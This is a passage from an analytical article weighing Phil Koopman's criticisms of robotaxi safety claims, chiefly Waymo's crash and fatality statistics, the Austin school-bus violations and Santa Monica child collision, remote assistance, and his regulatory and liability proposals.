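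New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo concedes that none of the five areas in its analysis gets much snow, and it is preparing to go driverless in Denver. Early results from recently added cities are encouraging. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 87 percent fewer injury crashes over 8.6 million miles. In Austin, where the institute had only about half a million miles to study, Waymo now reports an 84 percent reduction over 21 million miles.

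Remote help doesn't change the past figures either, because they measure the cars and their remote assistants as one system. It could affect later figures if a company has each assistant oversee more cars. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman adds that many incidents may happen because the car failed to detect that it should request help.

### Should only at-fault crashes count?

Waymo's headline figures count crashes regardless of fault, but some of its supporters say "no fatal crashes" when they mean none that a Waymo caused. Koopman noted in his May 2024 slides that Waymo and Cruise had also emphasized "at fault" crashes when they announced their first million driverless miles in 2023. He gives his reasons for keeping blame out of the main measure in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, a post he wrote between September 2025 and January 2026.

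Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unexpectedly that human drivers keep running into it. The driver behind gets the blame every time, so the robotaxi's at-fault record is perfect. But if it has twice as many crashes as a human-driven car, twice as many people get hurt, including its passengers.

Blame is also hard to assign. In one crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding car, and a person in each vehicle was injured. The company held the other driver mostly at fault and didn't count the crash against itself, although its own car had made a bad turn. Companies write these accounts themselves. After two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle on the same trip, their operator blamed the tow truck for towing it "improperly", and later issued a recall. Courts aren't much better, because a case can take years and a settlement may leave fault undecided. Koopman also worries that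 a company has less reason to build cars that avoid crashes when other people make mistakes if it answers only for the crashes it causes.

The best argument for considering fault is that many crashes caused by human drivers should disappear as robotaxis replace those drivers, which a count that ignores fault can't show. Of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 happened when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Koopman accepts that a measure of blame would be useful and proposes publishing it alongside a count that ignores fault, provided that someone independent assigns the blame.

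Koopman is right that every crash has to count when measuring net harm. Waymo does well even when every crash counts, so the choice of which crashes to count matters less in its case than the argument suggests. Rear-end collisions, where erratic braking would show up, make up about half of its remaining injury crashes and are its weakest major category, but they are still 48 percent below the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they did human-driven cars, but there were so few cases that the difference may be due to chance.

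### Counting the deaths

To compare deaths per mile, Koopman divides each death in a multi-vehicle crash equally among the vehicles, including Waymo's, regardless of who was to blame. The Argument explains why with an example. If two cars each travel 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, they have driven a total of 200,000 miles for one death. Assigning the whole death to each car would count that death twice.

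When Koopman wrote his post, two fatal crashes had involved a Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of one as it turned into a parking lot, and a third vehicle then struck and killed him. The other crash was in San Francisco in January 2025. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, recounts that a Tesla going 98 miles per hour plowed into a line of cars at a red light and killed a person in one of them, which bumped an empty Waymo. Seven vehicles were involved, so Waymo's share of the deaths is

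1/3 + 1/7 ≈ 0.47.

Koopman compares this with 0.63 for human drivers over 100 million miles, or up to 0.7 allowing for crashes that kill more than one person, and calls the two roughly comparable. But 0.63 is the wrong number to use. If fatal crashes happen at random at an average of one per 100 million miles, 0.63 is the chance of at least one over that distance (1 − e^−1). A count of deaths should be compared with the expected number of crashes, which is 1. Waymo's death rate is then about half the human rate, instead of three-quarters. A reader of the post used the national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the figure to 37 percent.

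So the slip made Waymo look worse. It doesn't affect Koopman's other conclusion, that there was far too little data to be confident. Zipper's Bloomberg essay erred in the same direction. According to The Argument, he took 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles to mean one death every 123 million miles, when it means one every 80 million. He then compared this with Waymo's miles per fatal crash, which counts each crash entirely against Waymo. The magazine calculated that, on a like-for-like basis, a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash every 56 million miles. Waymo's figure was about 64 million, but the magazine agreed that two crashes were too few to prove anything.

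At Koopman's rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it is better. The chance that a fleet no better than human drivers would drive *n* hundred million miles without a fatal crash is e^−*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is ln 20, or about 3. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

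This assumes that the system doesn't change along the way. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, agreed with Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong but thought the exercise worthwhile, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. The number of fatal crashes was two in January 2026 and may have been three by July. That month Miller wrote that the San Francisco crash made up a third of the statistical case in a report calling Waymos more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. The number may have risen again since. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) describes a Phoenix crash on November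 16 in which a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo and one person suffered life-threatening injuries.

The institute's data allow a fairer comparison than the national rate. In its four cities, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles off the freeways. At that rate, they would have had about six in Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had two, average drivers would have had a 6 percent chance of doing as well by luck. If it had three, the chance would have been 15 percent. The comparison is rough because the mix of cities differs. It suggests that Waymo probably has fewer fatal crashes per mile than people, but the evidence doesn't quite meet the usual standard of proof.

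The Argument contends that the injury data already justify betting on fewer deaths. That seems a good bet, but the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes doesn't apply to deaths. By Waymo's definition, the two fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones, whereas only about one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers is fatal. Waymo may have been unlucky, since its car was the one hit in both fatal crashes.

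### Has he moved the goalposts?

In October 2023, when companies were citing about 5 million miles, Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transportation authority that proving robotaxis save lives would take "100+ million miles". Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025. Yet in the summer of 2026, he and Yoshida said there was not nearly enough data to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman told a newsletter reader that he expected it to take years to learn how net safety turns out at scale.

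The charitable reading is that Koopman meant deaths in both 2023 and 2026, and that "100+" was a minimum. Human drivers average about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a comparison needs roughly that many miles to be meaningful. The 300 million figure follows from the same statistics and was equally true in 2023. Waymo then had two fatal crashes, which at his rate raised the miles needed to about 630 million, more than twice what it had driven by June 2026.

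A less charitable reading is that officials who heard "100+ million" in 2023 would have thought that many miles would settle the question. The marathon comparison he gave the same board encouraged this, because if 5 million miles is the first mile, the whole race is about 130 million. He didn't say what result at that distance would count as success. His objections about software and new cities could also continue indefinitely, since each software release or launch in a new city can restart the count. In his reply to the newsletter reader, he wrote that comparing robotaxis with humans is valid but "the net statistical approach is not", which would mean that more miles could never persuade him.

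The statistics support Koopman on deaths, since the miles driven so far don't settle the question. The criticism that holds up is that he has never named a result that would satisfy him. The institute's rate for human drivers could be used to set one. Waymo would need about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes, or about 351 million with three, for 95 percent confidence that it does better than human drivers. At more than 4 million miles a week, it should pass both marks by the end of 2026, unless further deaths have raised them.

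## How he judges incidents and what he asks of companies and lawmakers

Koopman judges robotaxi incidents one at a time by asking what a good driver would have done, without waiting for conclusive crash statistics. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, an essay from early 2026, he states that a robotaxi should handle every situation at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, who is better than the average driver. When a robotaxi falls short in a clear-cut situation that a reasonable person would handle well, he wants the company to remove that situation from the car's operational design domain (ODD) until the car can handle it.

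### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymos in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly failed to stop. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives an early count of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

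Waymo explained the problem to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, the software could determine that a car waiting for a stopped bus was in the way and should move. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated every car between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

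The violations continued. On November 20 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children traveled to and from school. Four days later NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request and, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, didn't explain why. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, conceded in a statement carried by The Washington Times that "our behavior should be better." The company told an Austin television station that its cars injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers did and that their performance around buses had improved.

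Koopman responds that no human driver could contest a ticket by pointing out that he had passed dozens of school buses without hitting a child. He is right about the law, and a few dozen events without an injury are weak evidence of safety. He is less accurate about the repairs. He counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but Waymo's filing shows that the recall remedy was the November update. The same filing supports his case on a more important point, because it dates the fault to a new software release. Most of the more than 100 million miles Waymo was citing were driven on earlier software, so they were no evidence of how the new version would respond to a school bus.

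He also doubts Waymo's explanation, because many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed. At least one incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on January 12. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

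The federal investigations are still open. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further Austin violation on March 25, 2026. On November 6 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, and said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total is not public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The update didn't fix the problem, as Koopman said in January, but it may have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, so incidents had much more time to accumulate afterward, and Austin's own count rose only from 19 in late November to 24 around mid-January.

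### Is 12 percent against 1 percent a fair comparison?

Koopman uses a rough calculation to dispute Waymo's claim that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, which is 12 for every 100 cars. The school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds. Assuming a population of about 700,000 and two cars per household, he estimates the human figure at around 1 percent. He doesn't show the division, but his estimate is about right, since about 300,000 households would own 600,000 cars, and 7,000 is 1.2 percent of that. In a later post, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he calls Waymo "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers.

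The comparison is flawed because a private car is parked for most of the day. By mid-2026, Waymo's fleet of roughly 4,000 cars was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 140 miles per car per day, compared with about 30 for a private car. If the Austin cars were typical, 200 of them drove as far as more than 900 private cars. Twenty-four violations among 900 cars is about 2.6 percent, which reduces the tenfold gap to a little over twofold.

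A better measure than miles is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, because private cars drive many of their miles on freeways, where no school bus stops, and Waymos drive many of theirs at night, when no school bus is running. Nobody has published that rate, though Waymo could work out its own from its logs. Its safety board reviewed figures on human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the filing contains neither those figures nor a count of encounters. The cameras on Austin's buses record the vehicles that pass, but the district hasn't said how many stop. Outsiders therefore can't confirm Koopman's tenfold figure or Waymo's claim, reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

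Koopman also argues that people are more "trainable" than Waymo's software, because 98 percent of Austin drivers ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. That doesn't follow, because few drivers would get a second ticket even if the fine taught them nothing. If 1.2 percent of cars were ticketed at random in a semester, fewer than 1 in 100 of those cars would get another ticket, which is below the actual rate of 2 in 100.

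Koopman's test still applies even if many people pass stopped school buses, because a careful and competent driver stops. But the test should allow for how often errors happen. Even careful drivers make a bad mistake once in a lifetime, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week covers several driving lifetimes every week. One bus passed in error would be weak evidence that such a fleet is unsafe. Dozens of similar errors that continue after the company knows about them are the kind of pattern Koopman calls a hot spot, and his criticism of them is hard to answer.

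### The child near the Santa Monica school

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road, passing between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, and braked before hitting her.

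Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately, as KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026) reports, and that a human driver would probably have hit her at a higher speed. The second claim comes from a mathematical model of a human driver. Waymo has a benchmark of this kind called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It assumes a sober driver who is already looking the right way when the hazard appears, estimates how long that driver takes to brake, and calculates whether the car would still hit something and at what speed. This is a demanding standard for reactions, since real drivers are often looking elsewhere. But the model covers only what happens after the hazard becomes visible, and it takes the car's speed at that moment as given.

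Koopman objects to this in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* A child stepping out between cars at drop-off time isn't a surprise, he writes, so a careful driver would have slowed down before seeing her. Some invented numbers show how much slowing down can matter. Suppose a child appears 20 feet ahead, and braking slows any car by about 17 mph each second. A computer driving at 17 mph that takes half a second to react hits her at about 11 mph. A person driving at the same speed who takes a full second to react hits her at 17 mph, so the computer looks much better. But a person who also takes a full second to react, but had already slowed to 10 mph, stops about a foot short.

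In the Center for Auto Safety's July 2025 podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he made the same argument using drivers' ages. Reflexes get worse from early adulthood on, yet fatal crashes keep falling until drivers are close to 60. His theory is that judgment matters more than reaction time. That is plausible, though older drivers may also choose safer times and places to drive.

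Koopman wrote about the Santa Monica crash roughly a week after it happened, before the NTSB had published anything. He contrasted a careful driver with a robot that drives obliviously at the speed limit, but this Waymo turned out to be going 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit. However, it had left the 15 mph zone only about two seconds earlier, and it had just delivered someone to the school, so it had ample evidence of the drop-off. It is unclear whether 17 mph was careful enough, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time and place. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March.

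Hindsight can bias this judgment, because after any crash it seems that the driver should have been going slower. One way to avoid this bias would be to measure how fast attentive parents drive down that street at 8:30 on a school day. If most of them drive at 10 mph, Koopman is right about this crash. If they drive at 20, Waymo's car was more careful than the parents, and he would have to argue that those parents aren't careful drivers.

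### What reporters use him for

Koopman comments on most of the industry's setbacks, usually in short, quotable remarks. In July 2023, when Cruise was expanding in San Francisco, he reminded Congress that robotaxis' many sensors were supposed to stop them doing "something stupid like run into a stopped bus", which one had done that year. On June 22, 2025, the day Tesla's robotaxis began service in Austin, he wrote that "boring rides are what we want to see for safety." Three days later he complained about how little Tesla would disclose. In 2026, after robotaxis had driven into flood water, he and Yoshida asked whether the cars "know better than to plow into a flooded road".

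Newspapers also quote him to add doubt to stories that begin with a company's announcement. Carnegie Mellon University has collected some of these remarks. When Tesla applied for a permit in California, he told the *Washington Post* that the real question was whether the cars would be safe. He thought Phoenix was a good choice for Cruise's relaunch, partly because Arizona regulated less. He can also explain the law briefly. When the *Post* reported on Waymos that didn't yield at crosswalks, he pointed out that a person who does this risks a ticket, a lawsuit or jail, while a computer driver in California couldn't yet get "a meaningful traffic ticket". He seldom has inside knowledge of the incidents he discusses.

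The university's page quotes him without the surrounding articles, so it omits the companies' answers, but his own essays include them. He quotes Waymo's statement to the Austin station at length before criticizing it, and stresses that the company said only that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers, which isn't a claim to have achieved it. This is a sharp reading, but in a footnote to his Santa Monica essay he quotes Waymo saying outright that it was confident of being better than people around school buses. He has written that any ambiguity in a Waymo statement probably hides something unfavorable. A reader who relies on him for the company's position should allow for his habit of reading its statements this way.

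### Suspending service

Koopman's most immediate demand is for companies to stop operating wherever they have a known, unresolved fault. For the school buses, he suggested that Waymo could keep its cars off the road during the hours the district named, avoid published bus stops at their scheduled times, use the district's bus-tracking app, treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, or put safety drivers back in the cars.

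The case against suspension is that passengers would travel with human drivers instead, who crash more. In Austin, the increase in crashes would have been small. If 200 Waymos drove a fifth of their miles during school-bus hours, and human drivers took over all of those miles, the average injury rates in Waymo's comparison imply one or two extra injury crashes per semester. That harm could exceed what the violations would have caused, but it is still small enough to accept in order to remove a known danger to children. Waymo never publicly argued that it was too much.

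Waymo has since shown that it can stop driving in part of its territory. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a June recall over cars that drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November the company recalled 4,488 cars after 11 cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes. According to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026), Waymo is keeping them off freeways until it has a remedy. Koopman had asked for the same kind of restriction with school buses, and Waymo left the freeways after fewer recorded incidents than it had with buses. Freeways are admittedly easier to avoid, because a school bus can stop on almost any street.

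He doesn't want to leave the decision to the companies, so he proposes that states give robotaxi software something like the penalty points on a human license. Enough points would force a suspension or a smaller operational design domain. He doesn't discuss adjusting the points for distance driven, but without that adjustment a large fleet would lose its license for a violation rate that would be excellent for a human driver. He also wants federal tests of the traffic rules that are most dangerous to break, including stopping for school buses, red lights and trains. He still holds that no road test proves a car safe, but a test could keep plainly incapable cars off the road and make a later recall easier to justify.

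### Explanations, and the people who help remotely

Yoshida and Koopman want a company to explain after an incident what went wrong, what it is changing and whether the change is working, with a public dashboard to track progress. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told the House that companies should have to report, among other things, every moving violation, every hard-braking event, every time a car blocks a lane for more than a minute after a safety stop, and the hours and miles driven by computer. Under such a rule, Waymo would have had to disclose its school-bus violations from the start, but the public would still not know the rate of violations per school-bus encounter unless regulators asked for that too.

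Koopman has long objected to companies describing remote staff as assistants who advise the car. He said on a Center for Auto Safety podcast that anyone whose mistake can cause a crash is a driver, whatever the company calls the job. His example was a Waymo that had stopped at a red light and asked a remote assistant for confirmation. The assistant said the light was green, the car went, and a moped rider fell while trying to avoid it. The January 12 incident in Austin, six months after the podcast, supports his complaint because the remote assistant there made the same kind of mistake.

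He distinguishes two ways of using remote staff. By his account, the people watching Tesla's first Austin robotaxis had to notice danger and intervene in time, which is hard from inside the car and harder over a data link. Waymo's cars are meant to stop safely on their own and then request help, so nobody has to react in a split second. But the remote assistant starts out knowing little about what has happened, other drivers are honking, and the employer may measure how quickly each call ends. Yoshida and Koopman divide human involvement into six roles (operation, supervision, decision, response, standby and maintenance) and ask companies to state who holds each one and when. The assistant in Michigan was making a decision. Koopman's rule wouldn't have given the right answer, but it would have made clear that the answer was a driving decision and that the company had to train and check people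 accordingly.

### Standards, local power and liability

In his 2023 testimony, Koopman asked Congress to make companies follow safety standards that their own industry had written. He named five, covering electronic faults, design limits, cybersecurity, road testing and, in his own UL 4600, the safety case as a whole. Companies would certify their own compliance, as carmakers already do for federal rules. In a July 2025 essay, *A Holistic Approach to AV Regulation*, he presented his approach as a set of "layered safety guardrails".

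The industry objects that binding rules can't keep up with software. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* argues that detailed engineering standards take so long to write that they would hold back improvements a company can sometimes make within days of spotting a problem. Koopman usually replies that the standards already exist. He also points out that when Mercedes-Benz introduced a car that lets its driver look away from the road, it did so first in Europe because a regulation there specified the requirements. In *Debunking AV Industry Positions on Standards and Regulations*, he adds that "trust us" hasn't produced lasting safety in other industries.

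The school-bus episode partly supports each side. Waymo updated its whole fleet within 18 days of deciding to, faster than any rulemaking could have acted, but the violations continued, so speed wasn't the limiting factor. However, nobody has shown that a company following UL 4600 would have caught the fault before release. Without such evidence, Koopman's strongest argument for the standards is the record of aviation and other fields.

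He also wants states and cities to keep their power over how robotaxis drive. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of robotaxi incidents, but state law prevented the city from ordering the cars to stay two blocks away from a fire. Companies complain that local rules create a patchwork. Koopman says the industry created much of it by lobbying each state for laws that put the blame on someone else. The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) supports the companies' position in discussing a federal bill that would override state safety rules for the design of automated driving systems and require manufacturers to submit safety cases. Koopman has promoted safety cases for years but has warned against a federal override.

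His most original remedy is a proposal on liability, developed with the law professor William Widen. Someone hurt by a driverless car may have to sue over a defective product, which can mean hiring experts to find a flaw in millions of lines of code. Someone hurt by a human driver only has to show that the driver was careless, for instance by running a red light. Koopman asks Congress to give a computer driver the same duty of care as a person and to make the manufacturer liable for any breach. He and Widen also list avoiding negligent driving among the requirements for an acceptable AV. He would bar companies from forcing claims into private arbitration. He is also concerned about ordinary cars with automated steering, whose owners can end up taking the blame for the computer's mistakes. He calls this a "moral crumple zone", a phrase AutoVision News used as a headline.

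Under this rule, a court considering the Santa Monica crash would ask whether a reasonable driver would have gone more slowly past the school, and NIEON would be one piece of evidence among others. The rule is harder to apply to the school bus violations, because a negligence claim generally needs someone who has suffered harm, and none of the recorded violations injured anybody. In *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, DeGeurin (2026) describes police and states still working out how to punish companies for such offenses. A fine meant to deter a private motorist means little to Alphabet, so Koopman's approach needs the points system as well as the lawsuits.
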